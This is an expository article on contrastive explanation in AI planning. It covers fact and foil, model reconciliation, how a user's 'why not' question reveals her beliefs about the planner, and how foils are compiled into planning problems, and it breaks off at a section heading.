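# What "why not" questions reveal about the plan a user expected from an AI planner

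## Contrastive questions, planning models and model reconciliation

An AI planner is a program that finds a sequence of actions leading from the present situation to a goal. People who supervise a planner often ask it to explain its choices, and many of their questions have the form "why A rather than B?" or simply "why not B?". Such a question also provides information about the person asking, because B presumably made sense to her. If B would fail, she may lack some fact about the machine or believe something false about it, and the question gives a hint as to which.

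Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2021), in *Using State Abstractions to Compute Personalized Contrastive Explanations for AI Agent Behavior*, illustrate this with a rover on Mars. The rover is at waypoint w0 and has to sample a rock at waypoint w1. It proposes to drive back to its base (the lander), perform a reset there, then drive to w1 and take the sample. A human operator asks why it does not go straight to the rock. Sampling needs a battery charge above 75%, which the rover does not have, and a reset at the lander is the only way to recharge. The operator's question makes sense if she does not know about this battery constraint. A system that could infer this from her question could explain only the constraint.

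### Planning models

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use the standard definitions of classical planning. A planning model *M* consists of:

- a finite set of *fluents*, facts about the world that actions can make true or false, such as "the rover is at w1";
- an *initial state*, the set of fluents that are true at the start (any fluent not in the set counts as false);
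- a *goal*, the fluents that must be true at the end;
- a set of *actions*, each with preconditions, effects and a cost. The preconditions are the fluents that must hold before the action can run. The effects are the fluents that it adds to the state and those that it deletes.

A plan π is a sequence of actions. Executing it means applying the effects of each action in order, starting from the initial state. The plan is *valid* in *M* if each action's preconditions hold just before it is applied and the final state contains the goal. Its cost, *C*(π, *M*), is the sum of its actions' costs if it is valid and infinite if it is not. An *optimal* plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost. A plan can be valid or optimal in one model but not in another.

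This happens in the rover case. In the planner's model, the preconditions of the sampling action include the rover being at w1, a storage compartment being empty and the charge being above 75%. The operator's model has no fluent for the charge. The table shows her plan under both models, ignoring the energy that driving uses.

| Step | Operator's model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Rover at w0, compartment empty | The same, with the charge too low |
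| Drive from w0 to w1 | Rover at w1 | Rover at w1, charge still too low |
| Sample the rock | All preconditions hold, and the rover gets its sample | The charge precondition fails, so the action cannot run |

The rover's plan is valid in both models, but in the operator's model the drive to the lander and the reset achieve nothing. If every action costs 1, the rover's plan costs 4 in both models, while the direct route costs 2 in the operator's model and infinity in the planner's. The direct route is therefore the better plan given what the operator knows, so her reasoning isn't at fault.

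The *user's model* here means what the user believes the machine's initial state, goal, actions and costs to be. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes these beliefs from the user's own tasks and goals, which a machine that works with people may also need to represent.

### Fact and foil

In "why A rather than B?", A is the *fact* and B is the *foil*. Researchers on explanation took the terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. His *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them are no use to the person who asks. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A peasant may explain it by the drought, which accounts for why the famine came this year rather than in other years. A member of the World Health Organization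 may explain it by the government's failure to stock enough food, which accounts for why it came to India rather than to other countries.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed that explaining why a fact occurred rather than a foil requires a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. His example was his own visit to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. The invitation from Monash explains it, but his wish to be among good friends does not, since he had good friends at both. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Lipton instead requires an actual difference, in which a cause of the fact has no counterpart on the side of the foil. He admits that the notion of a counterpart needs more work.

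In *A conversational model of causal explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) restates a view from his 1988 and 1990 papers that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". His example is the question why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan, which has different answers depending on the foil. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. If the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer may be that in 1945 the United States had no nuclear retaliation to fear from Japan's allies.

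Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications and brought this literature to AI researchers. He reports that most authors in the area take all why-questions to be contrastive, even when the speaker leaves the foil out. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leave it closed, but a poor one to why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot would explain either. Similarly, in the rover case, "The battery is too low to take a sample" answers the operator who wanted to drive straight to the rock. But if an engineer asks why the rover does not drive to the rock and recharge there from its solar cells, the low battery is as much a reason for his plan as for the rover's. He needs to be told that the solar panels are not active.

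Some philosophers dispute that all why-questions are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that people also ask about plain facts, typically because they are curious about how something fits into the world, and that they ask contrastive questions when something unexpected happens. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes an open dispute between philosophers who hold that every scientific explanation is contrastive and others who hold that none genuinely is. This dispute matters little when a user asks "why not B?", because she has stated the contrast herself, but it matters more when she asks only "why A?" and the system has to supply a foil.

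A person who asks a "why not" question may not have expected the alternative they name. For Lipton, a person who asks "why A rather than B?" presupposes that A occurred and B did not. He does not add that the person expected B. One can ask why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a late complication of syphilis, to find out what was different about Smith, without having expected Jones to fall ill. Miller links the question to expectation by defining the foil, B, as the case that the questioner expected. He bases this on research suggesting that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected. When surprise prompts the question, the foil is indeed what the person expected. But people have other reasons to ask, and Miller himself mentions curiosity and the teacher who sets an exam. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, likewise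 allow that an observer who got the outcome she expected might ask why the system chose it over some others.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that people often conflate foils with the counterfactuals common in explanations of machine learning. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the input that would have led to a different outcome, for example that the rover would have driven straight to the rock if its battery had been fuller. A contrastive explanation instead gives the difference between two outcomes. The paper recommends foils that represent the reasoning of the person who receives the explanation. Understood this way, a foil can show where her reasoning differs from the planner's.

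### Model reconciliation

Much of the earlier work on explaining plans had the planner justify its decisions in terms of its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a soliloquy. It may satisfy an expert who is debugging the planner and knows its model well, but it helps little when the user's model differs. They describe two responses to a plan that is optimal for the planner but looks wrong to the user. The planner can choose another plan that makes sense to her, though this plan may be worse and finding one is not always possible. Alternatively, it can keep its plan and correct her model until the plan makes sense in it, which they call *model reconciliation*.

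The model reconciliation problem has three inputs: the planner's model *M*ᴿ, the user's model *M*ᴴ, and a plan π* that is optimal in *M*ᴿ. Chakraborti and colleagues first break each model down into elementary statements, such as "the initial state contains *f*", "action *a* has precondition *f*" or "action *a* costs *c*". An explanation is a set of edits to the user's statements. Each edit either adds a statement that the planner's model contains or removes one that it does not contain, so the planner can tell the user less than the whole truth but nothing that its own model contradicts. The edits turn *M*ᴴ into a corrected model *M*′. The explanation is *complete* if π* is optimal in *M*′, that is, if

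*C*(π*, *M*′) = *C**(*M*′),

where *C**(*M*′) is the cost of the cheapest valid plan in *M*′. The *minimally complete explanation* is the complete explanation with the fewest edits.

A worked example of model reconciliation uses Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Its task is to carry a block from one place to another, and its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The tuck action both tucks the arm and lowers the torso. The user doesn't know any of this, so she would leave out the tuck. Her model lacks three statements that are in the robot's model: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking lowers the torso. The explanation only has to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. With that correction, the four-step plan is optimal in her model, so the explanation doesn't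 have to mention the torso.

Such a short explanation can stop working when the user learns more about the robot. Suppose she later learns from another source that moving also requires a lowered torso. She still does not know that tucking lowers it, so she now thinks the robot needs a separate crouch action, and the plan she had accepted looks broken again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation, which is usually longer but which no further correction can invalidate. In the Fetch case, it takes two edits.

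To find a minimally complete explanation, their algorithm starts from the user's model and tries sets of edits, smallest first, until it reaches a model in which the plan is optimal. They tested it on three standard planning domains with simulated users instead of human participants, creating each user's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. After ten deletions, two or three corrections were enough in the BlocksWorld problems, and one or two in a rover domain. In a logistics domain, the explanation needed four or five of the five possible corrections. The search also slows down as the models differ more. On one BlocksWorld problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

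A complete explanation must make π* optimal in the corrected model, so π* is at least as good there as every alternative, including plans the user never considered. The explanation therefore answers, in effect, the question "why this plan rather than any other?". *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, accordingly describes the foil in the 2017 work as implicit. The survey adds that a minimal explanation need not be unique, and that users in a later study valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory.

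The 2017 paper also assumes that the planner has the user's model, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can plan as well as the planner, so she can find the optimal plan in a given model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a planner would have to learn the user's model. They leave for future work the case where the user's model is uncertain and the planner has to refine a distribution over possible models in dialogue with the user.

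### A named foil and an unknown model

The Mars operator differs from the user of 2017 in that she names her alternative and the planner has no copy of her model.

When the operator names an alternative, the explanation only has to show that the direct route fails, not that the rover's plan beats every other plan. Sreedharan and colleagues look for a set of fluents that, once restored to the user's model, prevents all of her foils from reaching the goal. The operator needs only one fluent, "the charge is above 75%", and the facts that it is false at the start, that sampling requires it, and that a reset at the lander makes it true. When a foil would reach the goal but its plan cost is too high, the corresponding notion is the minimally contrastive explanation, which is the smallest set of corrections after which no foil looks better than the planner's plan.

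The problem is harder when the planner doesn't have the user's model, but the foil is evidence of what that model contains. Sreedharan and colleagues give the planner a set of candidate user models, ordered by how much detail they keep (a *model lattice*), and the planner uses the question to narrow the set. The operator's direct route cannot work in any candidate that includes the 75% requirement, so the planner rules those candidates out. The engineer's plan, which stops to recharge from the solar cells, cannot work in a candidate that records both that the solar cells need active panels and that the panels are off. The operator and the engineer get different answers because they asked about different foils.

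A planner can also respond to a foil without estimating what the user believes. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) grants that user and planner may have different models, but treats the user's question as an extra constraint and has the planner plan again under it. This avoids the risk of misjudging the user, but the system then cannot fit its answer to what she already knows. Sreedharan and colleagues show why one might want that in another version of their example, where the rover returns to base before going to watch a sandstorm. It could explain that it has samples to drop off, or that motors of a certain model need recalibration every 20 miles. Both reasons are equally good from the rover's side, but a mission-control operator may find the first easier to follow, while an engineer may get more from the second.

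### Three assumptions behind the inference

The step from a foil to a belief is an abduction, an inference from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Miller gives the pattern as the philosopher Charles Peirce formulated it: a surprising fact is observed; if some hypothesis were true, the fact would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. In the rover case the surprising fact is the operator's question and the hypothesis is that she does not know about the charge. A later version, by Josephson and Josephson, adds that no other hypothesis may explain the observation as well. This is the demanding part, since there are other reasons why a person might ask about the direct route. To pass from her question to her ignorance of the battery, a system has to assume that:

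1. the user expected the foil;
2. the foil works in the user's own model;
3. that model is among those the system considers.

An instructor training new operators could ask why the rover does not drive straight to the rock, just to check whether the explanation mentions the battery. She expected the detour, and her question reveals no gap in her knowledge. A system that makes the first assumption would wrongly conclude that she does not know about the 75% requirement.

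The second assumption fails when the user knows the facts but does not put them together. An operator may know about the requirement and overlook it at the end of a long shift. Her model is then correct, but the system rules it out because her plan fails in it. The word "works" is also ambiguous. If it means only that the foil is valid, the engineer's plan works even in the model of someone who knows nothing about batteries, where recharging wastes time but does no harm. To infer from his plan that he knows about batteries, the system must also assume that he would not include a pointless step.

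As for the third, Sreedharan and colleagues assume in their example that the observer is unaware of, at most, the rover's energy requirements, its ability to use solar cells and its storage. Suppose instead that an operator knows all about the battery but wrongly believes that the rover recharged this morning. She asks for the same direct route, but her model has all the details of the planner's and gets one of them wrong, rather than leaving any out. The answer about the battery may still correct her, since it includes the current charge, but the system would go on wrongly treating her as someone who hadn't known about the battery. Errors like hers are not unusual. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a user may be wrong about the planner's goal or the current state as well as its actions, and Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*,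 observe that people may ask a robot for reasons because its plan changed after it perceived something unexpected. Sreedharan and colleagues extend their own method to users with erroneous beliefs. This makes the set of possible models more likely to include the user's real one, but it also leaves more models that could have produced a single foil.

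## Finding the foil when the user does not state it

A system can apply these assumptions only once it knows what the foil is. The Mars operator named the foil, which was the direct route. If she had only asked "Why did you go to the base?", the rover would have had to work out what she was comparing the trip with. An *implicit foil* is an alternative that the user has in mind but doesn't state.

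### Do users name their foils?

Most methods for answering "why not" questions start from a foil the user supplies. In *RADAR-X*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020) checked whether people would ask about a specific alternative. RADAR-X is a decision-support system that suggests a plan, for example for fighting a city fire. The user can enter an alternative and ask why the system did not suggest it.

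For the study, they gave 35 students a simple logistics task. The students learned the rules, passed a quiz on them and picked the plan they thought was right. All of them picked correctly, given the rules they had seen. But the researchers had held back two facts about the task, so the system's own suggestion looked as if it could not work. A student could accept it anyway or choose one of two ready-made questions:

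- Why did the system suggest this plan rather than all other plans?
- Why did the system not suggest the plan that the student had picked?

Thirty-two students asked for an explanation. Of these, 12 (38%) asked about their own plan and 20 (62%) asked about all other plans.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a fair number of people want to ask about a particular foil. The 20 others also had a particular plan in mind, which they had picked minutes before, but their question didn't mention it. A system could not have told from the question alone what they expected, so a general question does not mean that the user has no foil.

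It is unclear how far these proportions carry over to other settings. Every student had to commit to a plan first, and the students did not word their own questions or have anything at stake. Valmeekam and colleagues expect that experts with strong preferences would ask about their own alternatives more often, but did not test this.

Students who asked about all other plans received a minimally complete explanation, which contained both missing facts. Those who asked about their own plan received a minimally contrastive explanation, which contained one of the facts, and could then request the other. Of the students who received the facts in two steps, 83% accepted the system's plan, compared with 42% of those who received both at once. Valmeekam and colleagues, who report these results, suggest that people may find it hard to take in everything together.

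This comparison is weak. The chart of acceptance rates gives percentages without counts. The 83% could be 10 of the 12 students who asked about their own plan, or 5 of 6 if only half of them requested the second fact. But the 42% can't be a share of 20 students, since 8 would be 40% and 9 would be 45%. The students also chose which question to ask, so those who asked about their own plan may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how willing they were to change their minds.

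### How listeners fill in a missing foil

The psychologists Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, ran two experiments on how listeners decide which contrast a why-question is about. For the first, they wrote five short scenarios in three versions each, which made 15 vignettes. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. Each vignette came with three alternatives to what happened. An alternative could change the action, the way the agent performed it, the object or the person acting, or it could be that nobody acted at all. The 200 participants all read the same vignettes, but Besch and Gerstenberg split them into four groups of about 50 and asked each group something different:

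- *Foil selection.* Someone asks, "Why did Sally open the window?" What did the questioner mean?
- *Prior expectation.* What could happen next? This group did not learn what did happen.
- *Closeness.* Which alternative is closest to what happened?
- *Hindsight expectation.* Given what happened, what could have happened instead?

Besch and Gerstenberg then compared how often each group picked each of the 45 alternatives. Foil selection correlated most strongly with hindsight expectation (.82), followed by closeness (.62) and prior expectation (.58). Hindsight expectation alone accounted for 67% of the variation in foil choices, about twice as much as either of the others. Prior and hindsight expectation overlap considerably, with a correlation of .86, but a second analysis, based on individual choices instead of percentages, gave the same ranking. In it, hindsight expectation and closeness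 predicted the chosen foil better than assuming that each option was equally likely, while prior expectation did worse than that assumption.

One version of the window scenario shows how hindsight can change the foil. Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would help but opening the window would not. At this point, a reader might expect Frank to do something. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader can guess that Sally was hot too, or wanted to do Frank a favour. The most likely foil is now Sally turning on the air conditioning.

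Something similar could happen with the rover. Before it moves, an operator who knows nothing about the battery would predict the direct route. When she sees it drive to the base, she may suppose it has a task there, such as dropping off samples, and wonder why it didn't sample the rock first. A planner that infers only her initial prediction would miss this foil.

The hindsight result also suggests that the user may not have expected the foil that best fits a why-question. Participants in that group said what *could* have happened instead, and a person can answer this with an event that she never expected.

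Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to planners. Participants judged what an imaginary questioner meant, so the correlation of .82 describes how listeners interpret questions but cannot show whether they interpret them correctly. Besch and Gerstenberg also told the foil-selection group to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scenario as they did. A planner that assumed this would go wrong in the cases that matter here, where the user doesn't know something the planner does. If the rover assumed that the operator knew about the low charge and the 75% requirement, it would rule out the direct route as the plan she had in mind.

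Besch and Gerstenberg add that their participants chose from prepared options, whereas a real listener must think of the alternatives. Written questions also lack the stress that often signals the contrast in speech. A user who says "Why did you go to the *base*?" is asking about the destination, while a user who says "Why did *you* go to the base?" is asking why another rover did not go.

In the second experiment, Besch and Gerstenberg gave four large language models the same vignettes and options and collected 50 answers from each model for every vignette and question. The table compares the models' foil choices with people's. Random guessing would match the most common human choice in about 5 of the 15 vignettes. Cross-entropy measures how far a model's distribution of answers is from the human one, with lower values meaning closer. The cross-entropy between two halves of the human participants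 was 0.86.

| Model | Vignettes where its most common foil matched people's | Cross-entropy | Variation in its foil choices that its own hindsight answers account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 1.65 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 2.63 | 3% |

The two stronger models often picked the same foil as people, but their answers about what could have happened instead predicted their choice of foil poorly. In the analysis of individual choices, none of the three judgments predicted any model's foils better than assuming each foil was equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot why-questions may have to state the foil. However, the models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. The newest model, GPT-5.2, dates from 2025, so the scores may understate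 what later models can do.

### Rules for supplying a foil

A system can also use a fixed rule to choose the foil. Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2021), in *A User-Centred Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose a design for robots that explain their actions, though they have not built it. Its first component, the interpreter, turns every request for an explanation into the form "why fact rather than foil?". For requests that leave out the foil, they mention two rules from earlier work. The first, credited to Lipton, uses the negation of the fact, so the question becomes why this happened rather than not happening. The second, from Hilton, uses the normal case, so the question becomes why this happened rather than what normally happens.

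In their example, a household robot collects laundry but leaves some clothes in the hamper, and its owner asks why. The interpreter assumes the foil is collecting all the clothes, and the robot replies that it is washing only the delicates. Negation works well here because the only way to leave no clothes behind is to collect them all. It works less well for the rover's drive to the base, because there are many ways not to drive there, and they reflect quite different beliefs about the rover.

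The normal case is usually more specific. But the system needs information about what the user considers normal, which depends on what she has seen. An operator who has watched the rover for months may know that it stops at the base most evenings, while a new operator may have no idea what it usually does.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) offers a rule that avoids picking a single foil. A BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent is a program that acts on explicit beliefs and goals. Winikoff represents its options as a tree with a goal at the top. The goal branches into alternative ways of achieving it or into steps the agent must complete, and the branches end in actions.

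His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can go to Ann's office if Ann is there. Or it can go to a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen. Asked why it fetched its own card, it would give six reasons:

- it wanted kitchen coffee;
- it had a card of its own;
- a staff card was available;
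- Ann was not in her office;
- it preferred using its own card to using a colleague's;
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the user instead asks why it fetched its own card *rather than a colleague's*, Winikoff's method keeps only two of these six reasons, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use that one. The other four do not help explain the choice between the cards.

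When the user leaves the foil out, the method works out the answer for every *valid foil* and gives all the reasons that appear in at least one answer. A valid foil is an action that the agent did not take but could have taken in place of the one in question. In the tree, the two actions lie on different branches of some choice, and each could be the first action on its branch. If the question is about the agent fetching its own card, the valid foils are fetching a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. By Winikoff's definitions, the answer for the shop alone includes all six reasons, so the user gets the full list even if she was only wondering about the colleague's card.

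The rule also assumes that the action in question is the first one the user did not expect. Winikoff bases this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation. If an earlier action had surprised the user, she would have asked about that one. Winikoff's method therefore leaves out the preconditions of earlier actions. The assumption can help a system infer what the user expected. If the operator asks why the rover did a reset, and not why it went to the base, she presumably expected the trip and thought it had some other purpose. But the assumption can also mislead, since she may have been mildly puzzled by the trip and asked only when the reset puzzled her more.

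An answer that gives every reason will probably include the user's own if her foil is in the agent's tree. If she wrongly believes there is a coffee machine in the lobby, her foil isn't in the tree and the answer won't mention it. Giving every reason also doesn't identify the foil she had in mind, so the system learns little about what she believes.

### Predicting the foil or asking for it

A system may try to predict the foil before the user asks anything. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tests this with a task in which people choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system recommends pilates. It adds that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility than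 pilates.

To predict what people would choose, the researchers collected 100 choices from 20 people who worked without help, and estimated how much weight people give to the intensity of an exercise, the person's goals and her preferences. Given two exercises, the resulting model correctly predicted which one someone would favour 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had expected only moderate accuracy because people's choices varied a good deal.

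The main experiment had 628 participants in five groups. Each participant answered five questions without help, then 14 with the kind of help assigned to their group, then five more without help. The AI's recommendations were right 71.4% of the time. The table shows how much participants learned, measured by their scores on the last five questions, adjusted for their scores on the first five. It also shows how often they followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

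| Help during the 14 questions | Correct answers afterwards | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | – |
| Recommendation and reasons for it | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, made first | 43% | 59% |

Participants who saw a predicted foil learned more, by a statistically significant margin, than those who saw only reasons for the recommendation. They made about as many correct decisions while they had help (56% against 58%). The comparison with random foils matters more for deciding whether a system should find the right foil, but the evidence there is weaker, because the difference of six percentage points was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise from the list was usually a reasonable choice, and they suspect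 that modelling each individual would work better than modelling the average person.

Better learning does not show that participants would have chosen the exercise the system named. The system always named an exercise other than the one it recommended. In a separate check on 50 new characters, the model of human choices and the model of expert choices agreed on 60%. When they agreed, the system used people's second most likely choice as the foil and still presented it as what many people would choose. This may be harmless for teaching, but a planner that used the same method to infer a user's beliefs would infer a disagreement every time, even when the user agreed with it.

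The planner can instead ask the user for the foil. Winikoff recommends this after a study in which people may have disliked some answers because the foil was not what they expected. In the exercise study, one group supplied the foil themselves by choosing an exercise before they saw the AI's recommendation. They learned about as much as those who saw a predicted foil, with no significant difference between the two groups, but they felt less competent, less free in their choices and less connected to the AI. Asking for the foil only after the user has raised a question might bother her less, because she has already shown that she wants to talk about the plan.

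### One question, several expectations

The choice between these methods can change what a system concludes about a user. Suppose the rover has just driven to the base and someone asks, "Why did you go to the base?" On most days, the rover has enough charge, so it samples first and goes to the base in the evening. Most new operators would send it straight to the rock. But the person asking is the engineer from the earlier example, who thought the rover would recharge from its solar panels at the rock and doesn't know they are off.

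| Method | Foil | Apparent expectation | What this suggests about his beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation of the fact | Any plan that avoids the base | The rover would stay away from the base | He is missing some reason to go there |
| Normal case | Sample first, visit the base in the evening | Today would be like other days | He may not know that the charge is lower than usual |
| Winikoff's rule | Any other first move open to the rover | One of those moves | He is missing a reason against at least one of them |
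| Prediction from other users | Drive straight to the rock and sample it | The rover would take the direct route | He does not know about the charge requirement |
| Asking him | Drive to the rock and recharge there | The rover would use its solar cells | He knows that it has to recharge, but not that the panels are off |

With the predicted foil, the rover would tell the engineer only about the charge requirement, which he already knows. Negation leads to a better answer because the rover has to explain why no plan that avoids the base will work, including that the panels are off. The drawback is that this answer also includes the charge requirement.

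Negation has its own problem because the foil it produces depends on how the system describes the fact. If the fact is "the rover visits the base", the foil covers only plans that never go there. That excludes the plan of an operator who expected the usual evening visit. To include her plan, the system would have to describe the fact as "the rover visits the base *before sampling*".

Winikoff's rule has a different problem when applied to the rover, because his foils are single actions. The direct route and the engineer's plan both begin by driving to the rock. If the rover compares only first moves, it cannot distinguish a person who does not know about the charge requirement from one whose plan accounts for it.

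Inferring the foil also risks circular reasoning. Suppose the rover guesses that a user does not know about the charge requirement, and therefore takes her foil to be the direct route. If it then treats this foil as evidence that she does not know about the requirement, it has only repeated its guess. Data about other users can make the guess more reasonable, but they don't show how this user differs from them. The only evidence from her is that she asked about the trip to the base. If she asked because she was surprised, the rover can infer that her model allows some plan that does not start with that trip. To narrow this down, it needs more information from her.

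The rover could offer her a few foils to choose from, but the options may influence her answer. In the exercise study, participants who rejected the AI's recommendation were more likely to pick a given exercise if the system had shown it as the foil. This effect was about as strong for random foils as for predicted ones. An open question such as "What did you expect me to do?" does not suggest an alternative and, unlike "What could I have done instead?", asks for her expectation. But she may describe only part of a plan, such as "I thought you'd recharge at the rock", and the system would then have to work out the rest.

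## Writing the foil down as a set of plans

Before a system can check whether an idea such as "I thought you'd recharge at the rock" would work, it has to express it in the planner's own actions and fluents. People state foils in three main forms:

- *A complete plan* gives every action in order: drive to the rock, take the sample.
- *A partial plan* gives some of the actions, perhaps with an order: recharge at the rock, then at some point take the sample.
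- *A constraint* requires or forbids something: take the sample without going to the base, or before going there.

A partial plan or a constraint stands for every plan that fits it, although the user may have thought of only one. Valmeekam and colleagues define a partial plan as a collection of actions and a relation specifying which actions must come before others. A *completion* of the partial plan is a plan that contains all of these actions in a permitted order, with any number of other actions before, between and after them.

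### Seven kinds of question

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues asked 15 people to question plans from three planning scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven types. For each type, they give a *compilation*, a way to turn the question into a new planning problem that only plans with the requested property can solve. The ordinary planner then solves the new problem, and the user compares the result with the original plan.

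Their examples come from a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to deliver two pallets. A robot must set up a shelf before either robot can put a pallet there, and it can't set up a shelf while holding a pallet. In the original plan, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry delivers both pallets, which takes 20 minutes.

| Question | Times asked | Change to the planning problem | Example of a foil, and the result |
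|---|---|---|---|
| Why does the plan use action A, rather than not using it? | 75 | A deletes a new fluent that the goal requires and no action restores | Tom does not drive from shelf 1 to shelf 2: 23.5 minutes, because he blocks Jerry's way |
| Why A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Keep the plan up to this point, apply B, and plan again from there | Tom picks up a pallet instead of setting up shelf 6: no plan, because both robots now hold pallets and no shelf is ready |
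| Why does the plan not use A? | 17 | A adds a new fluent that the goal requires | Tom picks up pallet 2: 23.5 minutes |
| Why A before B, rather than after? | 10 | A needs a new fluent that only B adds | Jerry delivers pallet 2 before pallet 1: 27.5 minutes |
| Why A outside a time window, rather than only within it? | 6 | A needs a new fluent that holds only during the window | Jerry delivers pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13: 23.5 minutes, with Tom delivering it instead |
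| Why A at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | As in the previous row, but the plan must also use A | Tom sets up shelf 1 at least eight minutes later: 27.5 minutes |
| Why is A not used in a time window? | 2 | The plan must use a copy of A that can run only during the window | Jerry delivers pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13: no plan |

None of the seven types gives a complete plan. In the most common one, the foil is every plan without a certain action, and only 35 questions named an action to replace it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) covers further constraints, such as using an action fewer than a given number of times or limiting the plan's length.

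The compilations also settle points that the user's words leave open. In the ordering example, Tom now delivers pallet 1 instead of Jerry. The constraint only rules out one delivery coming before the other, so a plan can satisfy it by dropping one of them. A user who wants both deliveries has to add that requirement. In the question about using B instead of A, the compilation keeps every step before A, as if the user had accepted them. If she would have changed those steps too, the compiled foil leaves out her plan.

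Users can add constraints one at a time to get closer to what they mean. Krarup and colleagues point out that users could in principle narrow the set of plans to any single valid one, but only if the user and the planner share a vocabulary of actions and objects. The compilations cannot express a foil that uses an action the planner doesn't have.

### Restricting the planner's model or the user's

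Krarup and colleagues write the restricted problem as *M* × φ, where *M* is a planning model and φ is the constraint in the question. By definition, any plan for *M* × φ is also a plan for *M* that satisfies φ. They apply this to the planner's model, so every precondition and effect in the answer comes from that model. They find that Jerry cannot deliver pallet 2 between minutes 11 and 13, but this doesn't explain why a user might have thought he could. She may have misjudged a distance, or not known that Tom had to prepare the shelf first. The system also cannot detect whether she has changed her mind by the end of the exchange.

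A system can also get evidence about the user by applying the same restriction to a *candidate user model* instead. For the engineer's plan to recharge at the rock, the restricted problem has no solution in the planner's model, but it has one in a candidate that leaves out the state of the panels. Of these two models, only the candidate is consistent with his question.

When the foil is a set of plans, two different tests apply to it:

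- A candidate model is *consistent* with the foil if at least one plan in the set is valid in it.
- An explanation *refutes* the foil if no plan in the set is valid once the user accepts the corrections.

Both tests may require the system to prove that a problem has no solution, and failing to find one is not proof. Sarwar notes that planning is undecidable in general for hybrid systems, in which some quantities change continuously, so a planner that returns nothing may have missed a plan that exists. If the system treats that failure as proof, it may reject the candidate that matches what the user had in mind.

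### Compiling a partial plan

To restrict a model to the completions of a partial plan, Valmeekam and colleagues use a compilation that Ramírez and Geffner published in 2009. Ramírez and Geffner designed it for plan recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from some of its actions. It works like a checklist:

1. For each action in the partial plan, add a new fluent that serves as its tick. All ticks are false at the start.
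2. Performing the first action makes its tick true.
3. Performing a later action makes its tick true only if the action before it already has one.
4. Add the ticks to the goal.

Suppose the engineer's partial plan is to recharge at the rock and later take the sample. If the rover drives to the rock, recharges and then samples, it gets both ticks. If it samples first and then recharges, it has the sample but not the second tick, so the plan doesn't solve the new problem. The rover may do anything else along the way, so the plans that solve the new problem are exactly the valid plans that contain the partial foil. If the foil leaves the order of some actions open, each action's tick depends only on the actions that must come before it.

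Valmeekam and colleagues apply this compilation to the user's model, which their system already has, and look for the fewest corrections that leave the compiled problem without a solution. In their firefighting example, the user wants to send out small engines, send out big engines, post on social media and address the media, in that order. She doesn't know that the two kinds of engine cannot go out together, or that the fire chief cannot address the media separately after the post. Either fact is enough to refute her foil, because every completion contains all four actions. If she had mentioned only the engines, the fact about the media would not have refuted it. Adding actions to a partial plan never adds completions, so refuting it never takes more corrections.

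### Counting the plans that fit

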